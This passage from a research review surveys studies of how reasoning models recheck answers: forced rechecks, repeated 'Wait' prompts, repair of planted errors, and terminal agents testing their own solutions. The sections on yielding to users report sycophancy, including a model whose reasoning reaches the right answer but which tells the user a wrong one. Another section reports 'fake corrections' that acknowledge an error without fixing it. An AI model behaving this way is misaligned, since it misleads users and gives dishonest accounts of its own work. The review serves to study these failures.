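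Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports in a correction that Fable 5 did best at high effort, not maximum effort, on Vending-Bench, where a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Success depends on a long series of decisions, so there is no single right answer for the model to reach and then abandon.

The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* describes a drop in scores on the benchmark Frontier-Bench at maximum effort. It also quotes Cheng-Yuan Lee, who developed the coding benchmark FrontierCode, explaining that more effort can lower scores there because FrontierCode penalizes any change to the code beyond what the task requires. In one example, Claude Opus 5 fixed a problem at its lowest setting by changing one character, but at "xhigh" it also rewrote the surrounding code. The rewrite lowered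 the score, but the fix was not necessarily wrong.

These comparisons include every task at every setting, so they avoid the selection effect in plots of unfinished traces. But models make a new attempt at each setting, and the published scores don't include intermediate answers, so a lower score at maximum effort doesn't show that any trace reached the right answer and then changed it to a wrong one.

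### Why published rates run from 3% to 33%

Zhou, Rong and Lin found lost answers in 3.4% of traces, while Caldarella and colleagues found them in 33.3% of Qwen3's traces on AIME 2025. Both rates are shares of all traces, so the gap doesn't come from different denominators. Zhou, Rong and Lin varied several features of their method, which gives some idea of how much each one matters.

| What changed | Lost answers before | Lost answers after |
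|---|---|---|
| Two right forced answers in a row required, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| Two right forced answers in a row required, 7-billion-parameter model | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Forced answers every 256 tokens instead of every 512 | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| Limit of 16,384 tokens instead of 4,096 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| OlympiadBench instead of MATH-500 | 2.7% | 3.8% |

The 2.7% comes from a single run on each of the 367 problems, while the 3.4% at the start of this comparison comes from eight runs on each. Most differences in the table amount to only a few traces. In the third row, for example, lost answers rise from five to seven among 240 traces.

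The choice of model made little difference among the models tested. Across the six models on MATH-500, rates ranged from 1.9% to 3.4%, and the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models had the same rate on the same problems. All six have at most 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger models.

A model can lose a right answer only in a trace that ends wrong, and Qwen3 failed more often on AIME. In the eight-run study, about 24% of traces ended wrong, and 14% of those had reached the right answer earlier. On AIME, 41.7% of Qwen3's traces ended wrong, and 80% of those had reached the right answer earlier. If that share had been 14% on AIME too, about 6% of all AIME traces would have lost a right answer. The higher failure rate therefore explains a small part of the gap, and the difference between 14% and 80% explains the rest.

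**Checkpoint density.** A 4,096-token trace has at most eight checkpoints spaced 512 tokens apart, while Caldarella and colleagues averaged about 373 per AIME trace. More checkpoints can reveal more lost answers. The test at 256 tokens found two extra cases, both in traces that had seemed never to reach the right answer. Nobody has tested one-line spacing on the same traces, so the full effect is unknown.

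A longer token limit gives the model more time both to lose a right answer and to recover it. Raising the limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens added less than one percentage point, even though the share of traces that ran out of tokens fell from 44% to 11%. The limit alone is therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap, at least on MATH-500.

Both studies count a trace if even one of its forced answers is right, so a trace with hundreds of checkpoints has many more chances to be counted by luck. Requiring two right answers in a row cut the 7-billion-parameter model's count from nine to three. On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses can produce a high rate even with few checkpoints, as they probably did in the Gemma experiment.

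A combination of these differences is the most likely explanation. AIME problems produce long traces and many failures, and checking after every line can find a momentary right answer in most of those failures. The AIME figure may also rest on as few as 12 traces. The 33% isn't an estimate of the loss caused by further thinking, because it counts an answer that appeared once by luck the same as one the model could give reliably.

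The better estimate of the loss that further thinking causes is 3.6 points, but it comes from one small model on MATH-500. The researchers also tested that model on AIME 2024 and found no lost answers in 120 traces. Only 12 of those traces had an early right answer, so even a 25% loss rate among such traces would be compatible with the result.

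## What happens when a model is told to check again?

Models start most of the reflection described so far on their own. Researchers can also impose a recheck by sending a second prompt, adding "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop, or objecting to the answer as a user might. The results don't carry over directly to ordinary traces, because the model no longer chooses which answers to recheck. An imposed recheck covers right and wrong answers alike, so any gain has to come from how the model responds to it.

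### Asking for a second look

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) tested earlier reports that models could correct their own reasoning. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again with the review in its context. It went through this process up to twice.

In the earlier studies, a program compared each answer with the answer key and ended the process as soon as they matched, so no right answer could become wrong. Huang and colleagues reproduced the gains with the key, then removed it and let the model decide whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, the school math problems, and on CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions.

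| Model and test | First answer | Up to two rechecks, with the key | One recheck, no key | Two rechecks, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

When a model uses the answer key to decide which answers to change, even random guessing looks like self-correction. If GPT-3.5 had picked a different one of CommonSenseQA's five options at random whenever the key showed that it was wrong, its accuracy would have risen from 75.8% to about 86% after two rounds, three quarters of the reported gain.

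Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first GSM8K answer 74.7% of the time. When it changed an answer, it more often made a right answer wrong than corrected a wrong one. Huang and colleagues give the exact share of each kind of change only in a chart, but the drop in accuracy means that GPT-3.5 lost about 16 more right answers than it gained on the 1,319 problems. On CommonSenseQA, the first recheck must have made about half or more of the right answers wrong. GPT-4's right answers on GSM8K fell from 191 to 183 after the first recheck, as mentioned earlier.

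The prompt told GPT-3.5 to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. In one example, the model had accounted twice for party guests who wouldn't come. When it reviewed its answer, it found a mistake and corrected the cost of the gift bags from $18 to $24. In another, it had correctly calculated that a month of yogurt would cost $75, but it again began its review by saying it had made a mistake, and it ended with a wrong answer.

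Accuracy also fell with more neutral prompts. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 88.0% when it was told that its answer could be either correct or incorrect, and to 91.0% when it was asked to verify the answer. The second drop is a single problem out of 200. Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 43.5% with the first prompt and to 58.0% with the second. None of the three wordings tested raised accuracy for either model.

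False criticism was also the main reason self-correction turned right answers wrong in *MatSciBench*, the materials science test. In 69.6% of these cases, the model had identified a problem that didn't exist.

Huang and colleagues traced another apparent gain from rechecking to incomplete instructions. In an earlier study, a model had to write text using a list of concepts, but the requirement to use all of them was clear only in the feedback prompt. When the first prompt included this requirement, the model covered 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt and 75.1% after rechecking.

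### Newer models gain more, especially where checking is easy

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five newer models similar rechecks without an answer key, and accuracy usually rose. One of their tests, SAT, requires finding true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula. Such values can be very hard to find, but a model can check them by going through the clauses. Another test, BBEH, is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. For the multiple-choice part of BBEH, the table shows the share of right answers that became wrong and the share of wrong answers that became right, calculated from the published counts.

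| Model and test | Right at first | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 0% | 74% | +17.9 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6% | 0.5% | 68% | +14.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0% | 0% | 100% | +3.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | −0.5 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH | 39.0% | 8% | 11% | +3.8 points |
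| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH | 84.0% | 3.5% | 25% | +1.1 points |

The SAT results are strong evidence that DeepSeek V3.1 verified its answers. If it had drawn a new answer each time, it would have changed about 21% of its correct answers to incorrect ones, but it changed almost none.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved much more like a model drawing new answers. It initially got 11% of the multiple-choice questions right. After checking again, it changed 77% of those right answers to wrong ones and corrected 12% of its wrong answers. If it had drawn new answers with the same 11% chance of being right, it would have changed 89% of the right answers to wrong ones and corrected 11% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy rose by 2.5 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

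Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easy the answers to each BBEH task were to verify. Rechecking tended to help more on tasks rated easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). The researchers suggest that Gemini gained little because strong models may already correct themselves while reasoning. Gemini also had fewer wrong answers to fix. The study didn't compare rechecking with a vote among independent attempts, so some of the smaller gains may come from the extra attempt.

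### Adding "Wait" again and again

With reasoning models, researchers can append "Wait" to the original trace instead of asking for a second response. This makes the model continue checking when it would otherwise have stopped.

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, extended models' reasoning 40 times in a row on 90 AIME problems, each time adding "Wait" or "Alternatively", whichever the model gave the higher probability. Accuracy fell steadily for QwQ and for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Accuracy rose at first and then fluctuated for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions and for LIMO, another open reasoning model.

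The rate of wrong-to-right changes stayed below 10% for every model. It was higher than the rate of right-to-wrong changes for the three models that improved, but it stopped rising after about ten steps. QwQ and the smallest model changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

| Model | Revisions that kept the original wrong answer |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-32B | 72% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 70% |
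| R1-Distill-1.5B | 58% |
| LIMO | 54% |
| QwQ | 32% |

QwQ was the most likely to change a wrong answer, but it rarely found the right one. In roughly half or more of these revisions, it must have switched to another wrong answer. The larger distilled models wasted many steps repeating their mistakes. A model that keeps its wrong answers may also keep its right ones, which would help explain why these models' accuracy didn't collapse.

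The improvement in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models came mainly from their shorter solutions. Zeng and colleagues sampled five solutions to each problem, and extra steps helped the shortest ones more than the longest. An added "Wait" may therefore be most useful when a model has stopped too early.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, found that the accuracy of three distilled models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters rose and then fell as their reasoning traces grew longer. On GSM8K, the smallest model's accuracy was 82.2% with no added "Wait", when traces averaged 385 tokens. It rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. The paper doesn't count individual answer changes, but the accuracy figures imply that at least 14% of the answers that were right with no added "Wait" were wrong at the end, as were at least 19% of those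 that were right at the peak.

On MATH-500, forcing the same model to write six times its usual length lowered its accuracy from 83.2% to 78.3%.

### Does "Wait" just scatter the answers?

Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall by a growing spread in the model's answers. In their simplified model, answers follow a bell curve with variance s², and the reward for an answer follows another bell curve with variance r². The centers of the two curves are a distance d apart. Then

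average reward ∝ (1/√V) × exp(−d²/2V), where V = s² + r²

The average reward is highest when V = d². Suppose d is 2 and r² is 1. With no spread in the answers, the average reward is 0.054. It rises to 0.121 when s² is 3, because more answers land near the target. It falls to 0.088 when s² is 15, because many answers land far from it. If the typical answer is on target, d is zero and any spread lowers the average reward.

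Extra thinking could therefore correct some answers by luck on problems the model usually gets wrong, while flipping some correct answers to incorrect on problems it usually gets right. Accuracy could then rise for a while even though the model's reasoning hadn't improved, which is why Ghosal and colleagues call the early gains an illusion.

Their evidence is the entropy of the model's answers, which measures how varied the answers are. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.02 to 3.0 as they added more "Waits". 3.0 is far too high to come from the final answers alone. Accuracy at that point was 78.3%, so the other 21.7% of the probability would have to be spread over tens of thousands of different wrong answers. The measure probably also counts differences in wording, in which case it is weak evidence of how often the answer itself changed.

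The bell curve also describes answers to math problems poorly, because a close answer is still wrong. Random scatter around a wrong number would seldom hit the right one, so it is unlikely to explain a five-point gain on GSM8K unless the model already gave the right answer some of the time. The first few "Waits" may have led a model with very short traces to do some useful checking. Adding "Wait" also helps models catch errors that researchers have planted in the models' work.

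The decline after the peak is easier to accept, though it may occur only when the model is forced to keep reasoning. *It's Not That Simple* (2025) also found that repeatedly adding "Wait" gave inconsistent results, and suggests that the model may alternate between solutions. By contrast, models that learned to write longer traces through reinforcement learning exceeded their earlier best accuracy when they reasoned for longer.

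Spending the same number of tokens on independent attempts worked better than repeated revision. With about 16,000 tokens per GSM8K problem, repeated "Waits" lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 11.8%, while a majority vote among separate traces raised it by 10.1%. Zeng and colleagues also got better results from voting. A vote averages out occasional mistakes, whereas repeated revision counts only the last answer, even if most earlier answers were correct.

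### Retrying work that failed

The effect of rechecking has also been hard to distinguish from luck on a more open-ended task. In *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025), eight models had to write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test that had a tempting wrong answer and didn't copy existing items. In one well-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

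Three judge models decided which questions failed. The model that wrote the failed questions then explained what went wrong, gave itself advice and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. But the model retried only failed questions, as in the early self-correction studies that used an answer key, so the share couldn't fall and the study couldn't record any right-to-wrong changes.

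Retries succeeded only slightly more often than first attempts, about 28% of the time compared with 23%. They did worse than first attempts when the models had to invent questions from scratch (about 13% compared with 17%), but better when the models could look for existing riddles outside the test (about 44% compared with 29%). Asking for a replacement without any reflection worked about as well as two of the three kinds of self-written advice.

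Of the retries that failed, 85.4% failed in the same way as before. A few kinds of failure were so common that chance alone would give 74.7%. The excess of about 11 points is real, but the 85.4% figure alone doesn't prove that the models ignored their own criticism. In one case, o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads that was already in the test, reasoned that it wasn't, and then chose it again with the same justification.

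Weatherhead and colleagues report that reasoning models gained less from reflection than other models did (0.036 versus 0.111). But their results for individual models average to a gain of 0.216 for both groups, which doesn't match those figures. Either way, reasoning models didn't gain more than the others. The judges' verdicts agreed only moderately with human readers' verdicts, so some recorded failures and repairs may be judging errors.

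### Yielding to a user

A model can change its answer when a user challenges it, even if the model finds no error. Researchers call this tendency to go along with the user sycophancy. The model may have checked correctly and still report a wrong answer. In a mistaken recheck, by contrast, such as the one where a model decided it had overcounted and changed 220 to 198, the error is in the reasoning, and better checking could prevent it.

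Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested small and mid-sized chat models on questions with short factual answers, separating the effect of a user's challenge from the effect of any answer the user suggested. Objections that offered no alternative turned right answers into wrong ones but corrected almost none of the wrong answers. The models changed their answers far more readily when the user suggested a specific one, whether it was right or wrong.

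Tran tried to correct 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had kept when asked again. Asking several more times fixed two of them, and starting a new conversation fixed none. Telling the model the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. The model often just copied the answer from the message, so these fixes don't show that it found its mistake.

Pressure without good information can therefore make a model much less accurate. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen and a Llama model gave up 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers under pressure but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. At those rates, pushback lowers accuracy for any model that is right more than about a quarter of the time. Qwen gave way most often to "Are you sure?", and Llama to emotional appeals.

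### When the reasoning holds and the answer doesn't

*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* measured how often a model's answer differs from the conclusion of its reasoning under pressure. After an initial answer, the model faced eight challenges in random order, including doubt, insults, appeals to experts and suggestions of wrong answers, none of which offered new evidence. For each question that Qwen3-32B had answered correctly at first, the researchers found the first challenge after which its answer was wrong and checked the conclusion in its reasoning trace at that point.

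The trace still reached the right answer in 50.7% of those cases on general-knowledge questions and in 50.0% on MMLU-Pro. The share was 32% on GSM8K, which had only 25 cases. The researchers expected a lower share on arithmetic problems because the answer is usually the last step of the reasoning.

In one example, the model correctly answered C to a multiple-choice question about where tonsillar tissue is found. The user then asked, "Are you sure?" In its reasoning trace, the model worked through the options again and concluded that the answer was C, but it then told the user the answer was D.

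The same model with its thinking mode off reached the right conclusion in only 12.8% of such cases on the general-knowledge questions. The paper concludes that reasoning creates the mismatch between trace and answer. Multiplying these shares by the overall flip rates makes reasoning look better.

| Share of answers that were right at first | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Answer turned wrong under pressure | 12.0% | 30.1% |
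| Reasoning still right when it did | 6.1% | 3.9% |
| Reasoning wrong or unclear when it did | 5.9% | 26.2% |

Thinking mainly prevented cases in which both the reasoning and the answer became wrong. These fell by more than three quarters, while cases with sound reasoning and a wrong answer rose by about two percentage points. The pattern was the same on MMLU-Pro.

The researchers also looked at the probabilities of the answer letters immediately after the trace. In a sample of 80 cases where the reasoning was right but the final answer was wrong, the correct letter was still the most probable in 84%, so an answer forced at that point would usually have been right. The wrong answers were concentrated in rounds where the user had suggested a specific wrong option.

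Having the model rewrite its answer to match the trace made matters worse. On the general-knowledge questions, rewriting corrected 13% of the answers it was applied to and harmed 56%. The researchers think the model picked up the user's wrong option from the trace, which discussed both that option and the right one.

### Pushback against frontier models

The same three researchers tested nine larger reasoning models in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), using 700 multiple-choice questions and a similar set of eight challenges. The table shows five of the models. The last column gives ranges because the published counts don't show how some of the answers that changed repeatedly ended up.

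| Model | Right at first | Turned wrong at least once | Wrong after the last challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 664 of 700 | 52% | 12–26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 of 700 | 40% | 12–22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 640 of 700 | 16% | 3–5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 576 of 700 | 13% | 3–5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 578 of 700 | 6% | 1–2% |

Claude 4.5 had the highest initial accuracy of the nine models but changed its answers most easily when challenged. Most models returned to the majority of the answers they had abandoned, even while the challenges continued, so many of the changes were temporary, as with flips within a trace.

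Suggesting a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective challenge for every model, which fits Tran's results. Appealing to the user's own expertise was usually the least effective. All nine models except Claude 4.5 were more consistent than GPT-4o, an older model without a reasoning phase.

Li and colleagues challenged only answers that were right at first, so a model could do well by refusing to change any answer. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) measured sycophancy and stubbornness separately on physics questions. GPT-5 was the only model tested that scored low on both, with one exception. The smaller GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano were not stubborn but changed their answers easily when challenged.

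Newer models can still be quite easy to sway. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which used questions about images, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed sycophancy in at least 40% of single-turn tests, and more often over several turns. The rate depended heavily on the subject, and both Claude and Gemini 3 Flash stayed below 1% on one of the four benchmarks. For Gemini 3 Flash, sycophancy rates measured from its reasoning and from its answers differed by less than four percentage points on every benchmark, which suggests that its reasoning was usually swayed when its answer was. Qwen3-32B's reasoning, by contrast, still reached the right conclusion in about half of the cases where its answer was swayed.

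## How well does reflection repair errors that are really there?

Repair rates in ordinary traces depend partly on how hard the remaining mistakes are, so researchers also test repair by planting errors themselves.

In the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5, a researcher could change "Six numbers are multiples of both" to "Nine numbers are multiples of both", which makes the total 44 instead of 47. If the model continues from the changed text and still answers 47, it has repaired the error. The researcher knows where the error is and can run the model on the unchanged text for comparison. If the model answers 47 from the unchanged text but 44 from the changed text, it could solve the problem but didn't repair the error.

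A planted error may not resemble the model's own mistakes, though. The model may notice "nine" because it would never have written it, but its own misunderstanding is likely to mislead it again when it checks. Every trace in such a test also contains an error, so the test can't measure how many right answers the same checking would break. The same limit applies to the result that a prompt fixed 43 of 62 wrong answers.

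### The same error in two places

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested 14 open models that answer without a reasoning trace. Tsui put the same wrong text either at the beginning of the model's own response or in the user's message. The model continued the response in the first case and wrote a new one in the second.

The errors came from three sources: 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as 1 + 1 = 3; 1,313 school math solutions in which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake; and 448 solutions in which language models had made real mistakes. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer.

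| Position of the error | Trivial questions | School math | Real model mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Model's own response | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's own response, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

Tsui defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in the model's response) / (success rate with the error in the user's message)

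The blind spot averaged 64.5%, so the models corrected errors in their own responses only about 35% as often as the same errors in a user's message. The share of errors they missed, based on the averages in the table, was about 71% in their own responses and about 20% in users' messages. Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%.

Tsui concludes that the models were able to correct most of these errors but didn't start doing so. Part of the gap may arise because the models stop too soon. A response that ends with "The answer is 3" looks finished, and in Tsui's example the model ends its turn there. In contrast, a model always has to reply to a user's message, and "Wait" makes it continue.

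An experiment on the models' activations fits this explanation. Tsui measured the average difference in activations between when an error was in the user's message and when it was in the model's own output, then shifted the activations toward the user's-message state while the model processed its own error. Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on the school math problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. With a stronger shift, the model occasionally started a new turn before making the correction, as though it were replying to someone else.

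Training seems to explain why some models start a check and others don't. In five common sets of ordinary training conversations, the typical example contains no words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two large sets of reasoning traces, the typical example contains 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Over 98% of those traces were about subjects other than math, so the model probably learned to start checking, not new math.

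Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Averaged over the three sources, Qwen3-14B corrected 11.7% of the errors in its own responses with its thinking mode off and 84.3% with it on. With thinking off and "Wait" added, it corrected 86.8%.

A learned habit of writing "wait" can therefore help a model correct errors, even if the model doesn't write the word in response to an error. But the test doesn't measure the harm this habit does when the answer is already right, and adding "Wait" to ordinary traces has sometimes lowered accuracy.

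Tsui also showed three small models their own uncorrected mistakes as if a user had made them. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 89.5% of the planted school math errors when they appeared in a user's message, but only 6.4% of its own mistakes on another set of math problems. Leaving out the two hardest groups of problems raised the 6.4% to only 12.5%.

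Much of this difference is probably due to what models know, since they make most of their own mistakes on problems they can't solve. Even so, a model's success at repairing planted errors is a poor guide to how often it will repair its own.

### Errors in an unfinished solution

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion. Each tested model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, and a second model introduced an error, for example by moving a decimal point or replacing multiplication with division. The tested model then continued as though it had written the changed text. The table gives each tested model's accuracy with and without the planted error.

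| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, error | MATH-500, no error | MATH-500, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |

Silver and colleagues call the recovery robust. That description fits DeepSeek-R1, but the other six models they tested lost an average of 61.6 points on GSM8K.

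Tsui's study and the one by Silver and colleagues disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B on problems from GSM8K. When the error was in the model's own text, the two models corrected it 27.5% and 58.0% of the time in Tsui's study (about 43% on average), and 43.1% and 41.8% of the time in the other (about 42%). Such rates look low in Tsui's study because it compares them with how well models correct a user's errors, and high to Silver and colleagues because they compare them with earlier reports that models can hardly correct themselves at all.

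The designs also differ in ways that could affect individual models' results. Silver and colleagues interrupted the solution early, so the model had to keep writing and might come across the error on the way. In one example, the changed text gave a worker's overtime pay as 1.5 times the normal rate. Llama 3.3 calculated the pay, then noted that the rate in the problem was 1.2 times and corrected the error. Rereading the question is enough to find an error like this, but it wouldn't reveal a badly chosen method. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the errors they introduced may be unusually easy to detect.

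QwQ's self-checking depended on how the solution began. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 66.4% when it continued an altered version of its own text, but 24.0% when another model had written the opening. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy in the second case was 87.0%. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's training tied checking to a particular style of writing. If so, QwQ checked partly because the text looked like its usual traces, and less because of the error itself.

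### Noticing an error and recovering from it

A model may recognize an error when asked about it but fail to recover from the same error in its own reasoning trace. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee et al., 2025) tested the two abilities separately in five models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The tests used four kinds of unhelpful text: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, and a wrong solution to the right question.

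In the first test, the model received the question and the text and judged whether the text was useful. In the second, the text became the start of the model's own trace, which the model could continue with no length limit.

The large models almost always recognized when reasoning was about an unrelated question. But when the same reasoning was placed at the start of their own traces, their accuracy fell sharply, by 92% in the worst combination of model and text. Even the first tenth of an unrelated trace lowered accuracy substantially, and the smallest model handled it 1.3 times as well as the largest.

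Yang and colleagues read 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model with these short openings. In 28, the model kept working in the style of the unrelated text. In 29, it stopped at least once to reconsider, but it only rechecked steps within its current line of reasoning and never detected that it was solving the wrong problem. These checks couldn't help, even if they were sound. Among 30 successes, the model stopped and detected the mix-up in 16, returned to the right problem while writing the final response in nine, and was right by chance in five.

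The models were less accurate at recognizing wrong solutions to the right question than at solving the question from scratch. These solutions came from a weaker model in the same family, so they resemble natural mistakes more than a changed digit does. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for wrong solutions and for complete solutions to an altered question, but accuracy still reached at most about half its level without the planted text. An instruction to find and correct mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 points.

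In Tsui's study, the same 70-billion-parameter model corrected 91.6% of the planted school math errors. Those errors were single mistakes in short solutions to easy problems, whereas Yang and colleagues used long traces containing an argument for a wrong answer, sometimes with a false confirmation at the end. Zhou, Rong and Lin found that merely stating that a wrong value was correct hardly affected final accuracy. They used a different model and different problems, but the contrast suggests that a mistaken argument is much harder to overcome than an unsupported claim.

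Sometimes a single wrong digit is enough. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, took DeepSeek-R1's correct reasoning, changed one or more digits in the results, and showed it to five reasoning models as "your previous thought". They included only problems that the model could solve without this text. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 had to multiply 38,697,082 by 4,133,991. Its new solution ended with the correct addition,

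159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082

but it gave the total as 159,973,389,714,262, copying the changed digit. The correct total has 388 where this has 389. The model had repeated the calculation without letting it determine the answer.

Cui and colleagues score each case by

rate = D / (2D − C)

where D is the number of changed digits and C is the number that the model adopts. With one changed digit, the rate is 1 if the model adopts it and 0.5 if it doesn't. On six word problems with one changed digit, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao all averaged 1, so they adopted the wrong digit every time. OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.67, which means it did so a third of the time, and o3-mini averaged 0.5, so it never did.

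When the prompt warned that the earlier thought might be wrong, DeepSeek-R1's rate fell to 0.83 and o1's to 0.5, but o3-mini's rose to 0.75. Six problems are too few to rank the models. Because the changed text was in the prompt, the test measures both how much a model trusts text it is given and how well it checks its own reasoning.

### Fake corrections after the first solution

The tests so far use errors near the start of a trace. *FoE*, short for "forest of errors", examined what happens to these errors as the trace continues. It took natural errors from the first fifth of a trace and inserted a prompt at different later points telling the model that something was wrong. Many of the responses were the fake corrections described earlier, in which only the wording changes.

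A model might write "Six numbers are multiples of both, not nine" and then subtract nine anyway. A study that counted how often models admit errors would record this as a repair.

True corrections dropped after the first solution even though the prompt had told the model about the error. In the first solution, 32.4% of responses were fake corrections, and only 0.5% denied or ignored the error. By the last solution, nearly every response was a fake correction, in which the model voiced doubt but did not act on it.

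One reason may be that early mistakes lead to later ones. The "forest" in the title is made up of trees, each with an original mistake as its root and the mistakes that follow from it as branches. When the researchers corrected only the later mistakes, the original one kept producing more. Correcting the original mistake slowed the spread considerably, even after later mistakes had appeared. A model that corrects the latest visible mistake may therefore leave its source in place.

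Reflection also became less thorough without any inserted prompt. Between Qwen3-8B's first and last solutions, the number of reflections fell by 62.5%. A measure of whether the model finished the checks it began fell by 68.2%, and a measure of whether those checks went beyond surface errors fell by 82.1%. Later solutions are shorter, which might explain why they contain fewer reflections but wouldn't explain why the checks are shallower.

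The effect on final answers is less clear. For Qwen3-8B on GPQA-Diamond, *FoE* reports that later solutions turned a right first solution wrong in 14.4% of cases and repaired a wrong one in 2.9%. These percentages exclude cases where the first and later solutions were both right. With a final accuracy of 58.8%, they correspond to about 6% and 1% of all questions.

If those figures describe the model's final answers, discarding the later solutions should raise accuracy by about five points. The researchers tried this by stopping each trace once several sampled answers agreed. Accuracy stayed at 58.8%, while token use fell by 45%. Perhaps the rule stopped some traces too early, or the later solutions did less harm than the percentages suggest. Either way, the result is stronger evidence that later solutions waste tokens than that they replace correct answers with wrong ones.

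### Agents that can run their work

A terminal agent is a language model that works by typing commands on a computer, so it can test a solution as well as reread it. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten of these agents on 89 tasks, with three runs per task. They used language models to find when each agent first had a complete solution. They then repeated the agent's commands up to that point on a fresh system and ran the benchmark's official tests. This showed whether the solution was correct before the agent checked it, so the researchers could study the agents' own errors instead of planting them.

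The agents checked their first complete solution in 99.53% of cases, although they weren't told to in their basic instructions. When they flagged an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. But they flagged only 61.43% of the wrong solutions and repaired only 49.36% of the errors they correctly flagged. The table shows five of the agents and the average for all ten.

| Agent | First solution right | Wrong solutions flagged | Flagged errors repaired | Final solution right |
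|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3% | 66.0% | 32.7% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 57.3% |

The stronger agents repaired far more of the errors they found but flagged a smaller share of their wrong solutions. This is probably because they avoid obvious mistakes, so the errors they do make are mostly subtle, and not because they are worse at checking.

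These checks clearly distinguished right solutions from wrong ones, flagging 61% of the wrong solutions and at most 10% of the right ones (a d′ of about 1.6). Passing a check was much weaker evidence than failing one, because only 51.52% of the solutions that passed were right, though this was higher than the 31.9% for all first solutions.

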